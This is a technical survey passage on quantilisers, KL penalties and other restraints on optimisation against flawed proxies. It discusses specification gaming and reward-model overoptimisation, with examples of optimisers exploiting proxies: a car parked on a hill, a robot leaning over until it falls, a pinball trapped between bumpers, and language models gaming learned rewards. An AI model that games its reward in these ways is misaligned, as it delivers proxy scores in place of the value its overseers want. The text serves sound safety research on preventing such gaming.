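The guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is harmful or neutral, but ordinary actions can also do good that the proxy omits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses the case where the omitted part of the objective can be positive or negative.

In Carey's set-up, the true value of an action is the proxy value plus a hidden reward, and the base distribution comes from human demonstrations. The hidden reward averages at least −k over those demonstrations. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to write something down but should at least get it right when showing how to do the task. The best guarantee then depends on how large the hidden rewards can be:

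| Hidden losses | Hidden benefits | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | Limited | Quantilising |
| Limited | Any size | Optimising or imitating |
| Any size | Any size | Imitating |

In the first case, even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. In the worked example, suppose each action can have a hidden benefit of up to 5, while the average hidden reward is still at least −0.1. Benefits among the lower-ranked actions can now offset much larger losses among the top ones and keep the average within that limit. The best choice becomes the top 101 actions, and the guarantee drops from 986 to 904.5.

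In the second case, no action has a hidden loss above 100, but benefits can be of any size. The maximiser still guarantees 900. Choosing among the top 14 actions guarantees only 893.5, because all of them could now have a loss of 100, with large benefits elsewhere making up the average. Carey proves that in this case no compromise between pure imitation and pure optimisation has a better guarantee than both. Any strategy can be split into a share that copies the demonstrations and a share that departs from them, and its worst-case result is no better than a weighted average of the guarantees for pure imitation and pure optimisation.

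In the third case, the only safe option is imitation. An agent that departs from the demonstrations must take some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. If the action it takes more often has a huge hidden loss and the one it takes less often has a huge hidden benefit, the demonstrations can look fine on average while the agent does arbitrarily badly.

When losses can be of any size, there is also no guarantee for an action that the demonstrators never take. This affects methods that maximise a weighted sum of the proxy and a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, because they often settle on a single action. If the actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any single action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so its hidden loss could be arbitrarily large.

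The essay *When to use quantilization* discusses which of these cases is realistic. For a fully general, autonomous task, *When to use quantilization* favours the third, because everyday actions can have large effects, good and bad, far into the future. Quantilising can still beat imitation on narrower tasks if four conditions hold:

- A modest improvement on human performance is enough.
- The proxy and the demonstrations together contain everything important.
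- The agent does not make rare, very large hidden benefits less common.
- The proxy rises steeply enough among common actions to justify departing from imitation.

Taylor's paper had already raised the problem behind the third condition. According to MIRI, quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The base distribution may then be acceptable only because its benefits balance its harms, and the quantiliser can keep most of the harms while losing the benefits.

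### Three games

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested testing mild optimisers in video games with exploitable glitches. Carey ran experiments of this kind in three simulated environments, giving the agents a proxy that differed from the true score:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The proxy was how far to the right the car was at each moment. The optimiser kept the car on the right-hand hill without going to the finish.
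- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward. The proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, but the designer disapproved of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimiser trapped the ball there, where it could bounce indefinitely.

The demonstrations were 901 human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the runs by the proxy, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate that fraction. The comparison also included a network that imitated all the runs.

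The quantilisers got a better true score than the optimisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous given these results.

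Hopper was a favourable case because forward lean correlated with good performance among the human runs. Selecting the runs with the most lean therefore selected better runs, even though maximising lean was disastrous. Video Pinball was the only one of the three games where the theory provided a guarantee, since the hidden reward there could only be zero or negative. The weak result may be due to a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The networks also only approximated the behaviour they were meant to copy, and the theorem does not cover that error.

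These were small networks playing simple games, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. They still illustrate why a quantiliser has to outperform imitation to be worth using, since it is easy to outperform an optimiser with a badly wrong objective, and imitation does so too.

### A base distribution that is both safe and useful

Taylor and colleagues call the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilisers. A random action from the whole distribution has to be safe, and a random action from the top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. For a coffee-making robot, random motor commands might be fairly safe, but almost all of them would only make it twitch, so the designers would need an extremely small q to get any coffee.

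The usual reply is to start from human behaviour. Suppose people operate the robot by remote control and make coffee successfully half the time. If the proxy scores successful attempts above failed ones, a 25% quantiliser trained on their attempts should nearly always succeed, and the harm it does that the proxy doesn't measure is, on average, at most four times theirs.

This reply works for tasks that people often complete. If people succeed at a task only once in a million attempts, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably. The guarantee then allows hidden costs up to a million times those of the base distribution. If one human attempt in a billion ends in disaster, the agent's chance of disaster could be as high as one in 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the unusually hard problems on which people would most like help.

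Instead of reducing q, designers could use a language model as the base distribution and prompt it for the work of a very capable expert, which raises the quality of typical answers. But the guarantee is then relative to the model's output under that prompt, which may sometimes be the work of a capable person with bad intentions. Prompting for an expert better than any in the training data also makes the output harder to predict from human behaviour. Designers therefore still need evidence that the new distribution is safe.

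Taylor also considered a version that limits the quantiliser's impact only in a chosen domain, so it can still have a large effect elsewhere. MIRI suggests this could keep more of the benefits of maximisation. To use this version, the designers must know in advance which domain matters.

### Costs that accumulate over repeated choices

The limit of 1/q applies to a single decision, and an agent that quantilises repeatedly can exceed it. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, one after the other, and the proxy is their sum. All numbers are equally likely under the base distribution. A 12.5% quantiliser that treats each choice separately always picks two numbers above 0.875, a result that occurs once in 64 times under the base distribution. If the hidden harm occurs only when both numbers are that high, the agent causes 64 times the expected harm of the base distribution, even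 though the limit for each choice is eight times.

With n separate choices, the factor can grow to (1/q)ⁿ. Ten choices by a 10% quantiliser could multiply the hidden cost by ten billion. The agent can avoid this by quantilising over whole plans. In the example, it would pick at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up one-eighth of all pairs, so the factor would again be at most eight. Long plans have too many possible combinations to list, but the agent could in principle build a plan step by step, choosing each action with the correct probability given the earlier ones.

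The problem also disappears if the hidden costs of separate choices add up. The expected cost of each choice is then at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, and so is the expected total. But this assumption can fail badly. Suppose an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records each purchase as a 1 and each sale as a 0. After a million minutes, that computer runs the recording as a program. If the base distribution for each trade is a fair coin toss, every trade looks ordinary, and none is more than twice as likely as it would be under that distribution. The sequence could still encode a dangerous program that coin tosses would almost never produce.

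Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed an approach called quantilal control for agents that act over time. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with known probabilities. The hidden cost attaches to states, and its average under the base policy has a fixed limit. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − η × the largest ratio, over all states, of visits under this policy to visits under the base policy.

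The visits are long-run frequencies that give later moments less weight, and η reflects how large the hidden cost could be under the base policy. If human drivers spend 2% of their time on a narrow mountain road and the agent would spend 20% there, the ratio for that road is ten. The penalty depends on the largest ratio because the worst possible hidden cost occurs in the state that the agent visits most often relative to the base policy.

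Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time. If future rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step, the policy need only depend on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random.

Quantilal control addresses the problem of repetition, within the limits of its model. In the trading example, it protects against the dangerous program if the states include the contents of the recording, because the base policy would almost never lead to a state with that program in it. If the designers leave the recording out of the model, the method gives no protection. It also assumes the designers know how the environment works.

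### Is a quantiliser only an optimiser with short plans?

Another objection is that quantilising achieves no more than limiting the length of a plan. Suppose strategies are random strings of bits. A strategy that takes n bits to describe then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of them. A quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ picks from the top 2⁻ⁿ, so it does about as well as the best n-bit strategy, or better.

The argument also works in the other direction. A short program can generate a long list of random-looking strategies. At least one of the first few times 2ⁿ entries will almost certainly be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and writing down its position takes only about n bits. An optimiser that can use n bits plus a small constant therefore does at least as well as the quantiliser. On this view, a quantiliser is no safer than a powerful optimiser with a restricted output, an approach that AI safety researchers had already considered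 and found unsatisfactory.

The argument is convincing for random strings but much weaker when the base distribution imitates people. A 25% quantiliser is then comparable to an optimiser that controls only two bits, which it uses to pick the best of four human attempts. Those two bits cannot produce a plan that no person would try. Picking the best of four fresh attempts also makes any particular action at most four times as likely. The equivalence covers only how well the two agents score on the goal, whereas the case for quantilisers also depends on hidden costs. The objection does show that a quantiliser gets most of its safety from its base distribution.

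### Stopping the search early

Picking the best of N random attempts is a simple form of early stopping, because the agent searches at random and stops after N tries. In the worked example, the best of 100 draws guarantees about 981, close to the 986 for the top 14 actions. The guarantee holds because the attempts are drawn at random, so no action can become more than N times as likely as it was in a single draw.

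Most AI training improves one solution step by step rather than drawing complete plans at random, and engineers often stop it before it fits the training data too closely. Taylor and colleagues describe this early stopping as an ad hoc form of mild optimisation. They also mention computer games, where designers limit how far ahead an artificial opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing against it.

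Stopping a step-by-step search early puts no comparable limit on hidden harm. The search may reach an extreme solution early, and a better algorithm will get further in the same number of steps. It is also hard to know when to stop, because scores on new data may keep improving while the true value falls if they are measured with the same faulty proxy.

### Choosing q from the reliability of the proxy

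The basic theory leaves designers to guess how large the hidden costs are when they choose q. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, proposed deriving q from a measurement of how reliable the proxy is. The designers first compare the proxy with the true value on ordinary actions that they did not use to build it. From this comparison, they use statistical theory to derive an upper limit on the proxy's average error over the base distribution. The quantiliser's average error is at most 1/q times that limit, and the designers choose the q with the best guaranteed result.

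In the worked example, the agent chooses among the top 14 actions if the average error is 0.1. If the error is 0.4, its best option is to choose among the top 28, which guarantees 972. The more accurate its proxy, the harder an agent can therefore search and the further it can depart from ordinary behaviour.

Gillen also considered an agent that is unsure of the true objective and gives each possible objective a probability. If the designers know how well these probabilities fit the true values of ordinary actions, the best strategy is sometimes no longer a quantiliser. That strategy may also drop the highest-ranked actions if their estimates are too noisy. In Gillen's toy examples, the limit on the error was an invented number, more than ten times the actual average error.

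The online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* considers whether to always drop the very top actions, where errors in the proxy are most likely to matter. If the designers know exactly how the errors vary, they can calculate the best percentile and have the agent take the action there, without any random choice. But the best percentile can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the errors. In the worked example, if the designers know that the whole error of 100 falls on the top action, the agent can take the second-best and get 999. If the error falls on the second-best action instead, the agent gets 899, slightly less than the maximiser's guarantee.

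Measuring reliability requires someone to judge the true value of the test cases. If the same people rate the actions for both the proxy and the test, the test will not reveal mistakes common to both sets of ratings, so the method handles estimation errors better than specification errors. In practice, a smaller q also usually gives better results in the short run, so a company under pressure from competitors may keep reducing it, and may learn that it has gone too far only after something has gone wrong.

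#### Penalties as soft quantilisers

Some more recent methods for training language models have a similar effect. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward for an answer depends on its rank among the answers the original model would give to the same prompt. Training also penalises KL divergence from the original model, with a strength β. Training raises the probability of only the top 23% of answers when β is 0.1, the top 5% when β is 0.01, and the top 1% when β is 0.001.

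If the reward is an answer's rank, scaled from 0 to 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of the top answer by about 1/β. With β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely, which gives the same limit on hidden harm as a 10% quantiliser. The cut-off is softer than a quantiliser's, because probabilities rise gradually with rank and low-ranked answers remain possible. The limit holds for the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

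Designers can also lower the score of unusual actions before choosing. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for language-model answers, because a learned proxy may be accurate only on typical ones.

### Agents with aspirations instead of maxima

All the methods above treat a higher proxy value as better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, drop that assumption. Their agent tracks several measurable quantities without necessarily trying to increase any of them. The user specifies an aspiration set, a range of acceptable expected totals. For example, the user might ask for ten apples or oranges in any combination, at no more than €1 each.

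The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which totals each action could lead to, and keeps its aspiration within reach at every step. Suppose there is one quantity, and the aspiration is an expected total of 60. The agent can start by considering any action, say one that leads to totals between 70 and 100, depending on what it does later. It then looks for an action on the other side of the target, say one that leads to totals between 20 and 50. It chooses between the two with equal probability, aiming for 70 if it takes the first and 50 if it takes the second, so the expected total is 60. If the first action could have led to a total of 60, the agent would have taken it with certainty.

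This method works for any aspiration that is achievable at the start, and it is fairly fast, since planning time is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. In numerical experiments, the number of preparatory searches was also roughly proportional to the number of quantities, although Dima and colleagues could not prove that it always is.

Because the agent is free to consider any action, it can also take other concerns into account. It could prefer actions close to a default policy learned from people, as a quantiliser does. It could also avoid states with a high "disordering potential", meaning states from which a malfunctioning agent could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against optimising these safety measures too. They suggest combining them into a score and choosing an action at random, with safer actions more likely.

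#### Targets without a hidden maximum

Aspirations can also apply to probabilities. A user could ask for 1,000 paperclips with a probability between 95% and 97%. The agent would then have no reason to keep spending resources to become more certain of success, as it would if asked simply for 1,000 paperclips. If the user asks only for a total above some minimum, the agent begins as a satisficer. But its aspiration usually narrows as it acts, so it may later avoid the highest totals even where a satisficer could accept them.

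An aspiration about an average can allow wide variation. An agent that has to make ten cups of tea on average could make none half the time and 20 the other half. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest favouring actions that keep variance low. The basic method also needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no state repeats, although they expect agents could learn approximations in more complex settings.

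Some critics reply that any consistent behaviour can be described as maximising some function, so no agent can avoid maximising. Even if this description is correct, it does not show that the agent found its plan by searching for the highest value, which is the kind of search that tends to find extreme plans. A stronger criticism is that a capable agent can do great harm while pursuing a moderate target if the target leaves out something important. The aspiration set restricts only the quantities the user has named. An agent that buys ten apples at the right price could still get them in a harmful way, and the guarantee does not limit that harm. A quantiliser also limits harms that nobody has named, but only if its designers have a base distribution in which those harms are already rare.

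## The mathematics that robust optimisation and mild optimisation share

A quantiliser picks at random among good actions, but it is also the exact solution to a worst-case optimisation problem. The uncertainty set in that problem contains possible hidden costs instead of possible crate weights. Many AI developers instead restrain their models with a KL penalty, which also has a worst-case form. The two restraints protect against different errors, and the difference matters most when an error is rare and very large.

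### The quantiliser as a robust solution

As before, p(a) is the base probability of action a, and P(a) is the agent's probability of choosing it. Write U(a) for the proxy value and c(a) for the hidden cost, so the true value is U(a) − c(a). The designers do not know c, but they believe that it is never negative and that it averages at most C under the base distribution. The robust problem is

maximise over P the smallest value of Σ P(a)[U(a) − c(a)] over all such c.

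Imagine an adversary who sees P and then chooses the costs. If the adversary spends the whole budget on one action, that action costs C/p(a), and the agent's expected cost is C × P(a)/p(a). Dividing the budget between several actions only averages such figures. The adversary therefore picks the action with the largest ratio of P(a) to p(a), and the problem becomes

maximise Σ P(a)U(a) − C × the largest ratio P(a)/p(a).

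For a single decision, this is the objective of Kosoy's quantilal control, with C in place of η.

Suppose no ratio may exceed 1/q. The agent does best by acting as a quantiliser: it gives the top action as much probability as the cap allows, which is p(a)/q, then does the same for each next action until the probabilities add up to one. The designers then only have to choose the q that maximises the average proxy value of the top q minus C/q. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions and C = 0.1, the best choice is the top 14 actions, with a guarantee of 986.4.

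No other strategy guarantees more. The adversary can lower every action worth more than 986.4 to exactly that value, by charging 13.6 for the top action, 12.6 for the next, and so on down to 0.6 for the fourteenth. These charges add up to 100, or an average of 0.1 over the 1,000 actions, so they use the whole budget. With these costs, no action is worth more than 986.4. In general, the best guarantee is the value t that solves

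Σ p(a) max(U(a) − t, 0) = C.

If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when t is positive.

Jessica Taylor derived the quantiliser from a problem of this kind in an online post, dated January 2016 in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*. Taylor's version limits the average size of the proxy's errors in either direction. The answer is still the quantiliser, because the adversary gains nothing by making an action better than its proxy value.

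Carey limits only the net average, so hidden benefits can offset hidden losses. Suppose no hidden benefit exceeds 5 and the net average is at least −0.1. Each action then falls short of the best case, a hidden benefit of 5, by a non-negative amount that averages at most 5.1. The same derivation applies if the designers add 5 to every proxy value and raise the budget from 0.1 to 5.1. This explains why small hidden benefits weakened the guarantee so much in the earlier example.

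### The best q and the worst α

The quantiliser's weights, P(a)/p(a), lie between 0 and 1/q and average one under the base distribution. CVaR puts the same limits on its weights, with α in place of q. The quantiliser's average proxy value is therefore

min over t of { t + (1/q) E[max(U − t, 0)] },

which is the CVaR formula with proxy values in place of losses. For the four recorded losses 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average of the worst half was 6.5. If four equally likely actions have proxy values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, a 50% quantiliser chooses between the top two and averages 6.5.

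CVaR and quantilisation differ in who chooses the weights. With CVaR, an imagined adversary shifts weight towards bad outcomes, and the planner looks for a plan that does well anyway. With quantilisation, the agent shifts weight towards the actions it prefers. Reducing α or q gives whoever chooses the weights more freedom, so a smaller α makes the planner more cautious, while a smaller q makes the agent less cautious.

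A quantiliser's safety therefore comes from the cap on its weights, which limits how much harm an adversary can do with a fixed budget of hidden cost. The CVaR formula describes only how well the quantiliser scores on the proxy.

### A KL penalty as protection against an adversary

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to maximise a reward learned from people's ratings. They usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, to keep the new model close to the kind of answers on which the learned reward is reasonably accurate. Write the strength of the penalty as 1/β, so a smaller β means a stronger penalty. (In the previous section, β was the strength itself.) The agent maximises

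Σ P(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(P‖p), where KL(P‖p) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/p(a)).

Now suppose an adversary can reduce the reward of each action by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) is an increase. The adversary must satisfy

Σ p(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

For any permitted Δ,

β Σ P(a)Δ(a) − KL(P‖p) = Σ P(a) ln[ p(a) exp(βΔ(a)) / P(a) ] ≤ ln Σ p(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The second follows from the adversary's constraint. Together they show that the expected reduction is at most (1/β) KL(P‖p). The adversary reaches this limit by choosing Δ(a) = (1/β) ln(P(a)/p(a)), which satisfies the constraint because p(a) exp(βΔ(a)) then equals P(a), and these probabilities sum to one. The penalty therefore equals the worst expected reduction, so an agent that maximises the penalised reward also maximises its worst-case reward.

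The best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(βU(a)) and rescales the results to sum to one. For the four actions worth 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a penalty strength of 10, the probabilities are 17%, 19%, 21% and 43%. These are the same weights that the adversary chose in the KL ball around the four recorded losses. The policy's average proxy value is 5.44, or 4.69 after subtracting the penalty. The adversary reduces the best action's reward by 5.31 and raises the others by 3.69, 2.69 and 1.69. Every action is then worth 4.69, so the agent gains nothing by choosing differently in the worst case, as with the quantiliser.

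A KL penalty can also restrain the adversary instead of the agent. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers an agent that is unsure what reward an answer deserves. An adversary changes the probabilities of the possible rewards and pays λ for each unit of KL divergence, which replaces the answer's average reward with

−λ ln E[exp(−reward/λ)].

Suppose one answer is certain to get a reward of 8, while another gets 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The second has the higher average, 9, but with λ = 5 its adjusted reward is 7.5, so the agent prefers the first. This adjustment penalises answers whose reward is uncertain, whereas the usual penalty discourages unusual answers. Developers can use both and set their strengths separately.

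### What the published proofs assume

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proved the KL result for a single choice among finitely many actions. Its adversary incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction in reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) turned that penalty into the constraint above and extended the result to agents that act over time. The constraint must then hold separately in every state. The guarantee covers errors in the reward, but not errors in the model of how actions change the world.

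In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved more generally that any concave objective has a worst-case form if it meets a mild continuity condition, the sets of states and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and the rewards are bounded. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) works in the other direction, starting from a set of possible reward errors and deriving the penalty that protects against them.

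*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies agents that receive a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices. Its theorem assumes that rewards are finite and that the agent takes every action with positive probability. It also allows the adversary a positive slack ε. The expected reward plus the entropy bonus equals the worst-case expected reward only when ε is zero, because any slack lowers the worst case by ε. The same policy is still best, because the reduction is the same for every policy.

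A more serious problem, as Brekelmans and colleagues point out, is that the entropy result covers only increases in the reward. An entropy bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform base distribution, but the objective is higher by (ln n)/β for n actions. In the four-action example, it is 18.6 instead of 4.69, although no action has a proxy value above 10. The adversary's constraint becomes Σ exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1, without the base probabilities, so no Δ(a) can be positive and the adversary cannot lower any reward. Eysenbach and Levine also warn that the method is not robust for the reward on which the agent trains. Using KL divergence in the analysis fixes the problem, because the guaranteed value is lower and the adversary can then reduce some rewards.

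Even with KL divergence, the reductions cannot be positive on average under the base distribution. A hidden cost that is never negative therefore breaks the constraint unless it is zero everywhere. The designers can still use the result if they subtract a constant from the cost until it meets the constraint, and then lower the guarantee by the same constant:

true value ≥ penalised value − (1/β) ln Σ p(a) exp(βc(a)).

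The quantiliser's guarantee is the average proxy value minus C/q, so it depends on the cost only through its average. The KL guarantee depends on the average of an exponential of the cost.

### One rare, very large error

Suppose one action has a base probability of one in a million and a hidden cost of one million, while all other actions have none. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is 1. A 1% quantiliser takes the action with probability at most 1 in 10,000, so its expected hidden cost is at most 100. With a KL penalty of strength 10, the constant in the guarantee is about 999,860, nearly the action's full hidden cost. It is this large because, for an action this rare, the constraint on Δ covers a reduction of at most 10 × ln(1,000,000), or about 138, even if the adversary raises every other reward without limit.

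The guarantee is weak because the protection itself has a gap. If all the other actions have equal proxy values and the harmful one scores 92 points higher, the penalised agent takes the harmful action about 1% of the time. If it scores 184 points higher, the agent takes it 99% of the time. The quantiliser takes it at most one time in 10,000, however high its proxy value is.

Limiting the range of proxy values restores some protection. If they all lie within a range R, the penalised agent makes no action more than exp(βR) times as likely. With a range of 30 and a penalty strength of 10 (β = 0.1), that factor is about 20, roughly the same limit as for a 5% quantiliser.

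*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this weakness. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the chance of a reward above x is 1/x² under the base policy, an agent can raise its average reward by at least 100 by earning more than 10,000 in 1% of cases. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.13. Earning more than a million in 0.01% of cases also raises the average by at least 100, but requires a divergence of only about 0.002. If the chance is instead exp(−x), the divergence is close to 100 in both cases.

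When the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy, such a policy can have a true value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find these policies, but their theorem shows that a small KL divergence does not rule them out.

A cap on the ratio limits hidden harm, but it does not ensure that the agent does anything useful. Kwa and colleagues also analysed random choice among actions with a proxy value above a threshold, which is a form of quantilisation. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base distribution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 receives 1,000 undeserved points, and the scores are otherwise accurate. A 0.1% quantiliser picks only from those answers, so its answers are no better than average. A 10% quantiliser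 picks one of them 1% of the time, and its answers are about 1.7 standard deviations better than average if quality is normally distributed.

### Restraints between the two

The KL divergence and the largest ratio are two ends of a family called Rényi divergences. The divergence of order k is

(1/(k − 1)) ln Σ p(a) (P(a)/p(a))ᵏ.

As k approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As k grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. A larger k gives more weight to actions the agent has made much more likely.

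Each order of divergence suits a different kind of error. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, a limit on the divergence of order k also limits the expected hidden cost. The limit on cost depends on the average of c raised to the power k/(k − 1) under the base distribution. For order 2, this is the average squared cost. As the order grows, the power falls towards one, the quantiliser's case.

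In the table below, a near-imitator copies the base distribution but takes the one-in-a-million action 1% of the time. Its expected hidden cost is 10,000, compared with at most 100 for a 1% quantiliser.

| Measure of departure from the base distribution | What the guarantee depends on | Near-imitator | 1% quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average of exp(βc) | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | Average of c² | 4.6 | 4.6 |
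| Logarithm of the largest ratio | Average of c | 9.2 | 4.6 |

KL divergence makes the more dangerous of the two agents look much closer to the base distribution. The divergence of order 2 ranks them correctly, but by a margin of only about 0.01. The largest ratio separates them clearly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that Rényi penalties can keep expected reward finite where KL penalties fail. They study reward tails that shrink like exp(−xᶿ), with θ below one. With these tails, the average of the exponential of the reward is infinite, but the average of every power of the reward is finite. Tails like 1/x² are heavier still and require a Rényi penalty of order above 2.

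#### Errors that leave the proxy correlated with the truth

Order 2 also appears in a robust problem with a different uncertainty set. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. If both rewards have mean zero and standard deviation one, the true reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some unknown quantity that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses that quantity. For a policy with an average proxy reward of m, the worst-case true reward is

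r·m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here χ² is the average of (P(a)/p(a))² under the base distribution, minus one. For a quantiliser it equals 1/q − 1.

This formula shows how quickly harder selection can become harmful, even with a good proxy. If a normally distributed proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, choosing from the top 25% guarantees an expected true reward of at least 0.63 standard deviations above the base average, and choosing from the top 10% guarantees at least 0.52. For the top 1%, the worst case is 1.78 standard deviations below the average. These figures allow for any pattern of error consistent with the correlation, including errors concentrated among the top-scoring actions. If the errors were independent of the proxy, harder selection would keep raising the expected true reward.

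Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the agent avoids actions that the base policy never takes, because the correlation gives no information about them. The cap on the ratio and the KL penalty have the same limitation, since the ratio and the divergence become infinite if the agent takes one of those actions.

### Whether real errors belong to these sets

The proofs show which errors a restraint covers, but not whether a real reward has errors of that kind. The drug company based its uncertainty set on how much its raw materials varied. A developer who tunes a KL penalty by trial and error has not measured anything comparable. The worst-case form shows what the developer would have to believe for the guarantee to be useful.

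It is also easy to find a worst-case problem that a given policy solves. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any collection of possible rewards, there is some other reward for which entropy-regularised training produces the robust policy. The proof first solves the robust problem and then defines the new reward as the logarithm of the resulting policy's probabilities, so using this reward saves no work. Ortega and Lee similarly point out that one can always construct an objective that a given policy maximises.

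The quantiliser's condition is the easiest to test, because designers can estimate an average cost by sampling actions from the base distribution. But a sample of 1,000 would miss the one-in-a-million action 99.9% of the time, and the estimated cost would then be zero instead of 1. Even if the action appeared in the sample, someone would have to recognise the harm.

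## Measured results of hedging a learned reward

Language models are a practical way to test these restraints, because their proxy is often a reward model. To build one, a developer asks people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second language model, adapted to output a single number, is then trained to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. The developer then trains the original language model by reinforcement learning, with this score as the objective. Best-of-n sampling raises the score without further training. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest.

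### The rise and fall of the true score

Checking whether higher scores mean better answers would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

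As the researchers optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The change in gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second falls more slowly and is back at its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

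Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of the true score, harder selection would give smaller gains than the proxy predicted, but the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the "extremal" form of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were better in a reward model's training examples, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps.

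The models in this experiment are very small by 2026 standards. The design also leaves out specification errors, because the gold model is right by definition. If human raters reward something other than what the developer wants, the real curve could turn down earlier than the measured one.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose the true scores of the original model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. By the same inequality that turns a KL penalty into a worst case, a policy with KL divergence K can improve the average true score by at most

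K/t + tσ²/2, for any t > 0.

The best choice of t limits the gain to σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. The gain is therefore at most two standard deviations at a divergence of 2, and at most four at a divergence of 8. This explains why the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence.

The number of comparisons also limits the possible gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, even perfect use of the data cannot produce a gain larger than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM). Under this rule, doubling the number of comparisons raises the budget by only about 0.7 units of divergence.

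The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and accurate labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the √(ln M) curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

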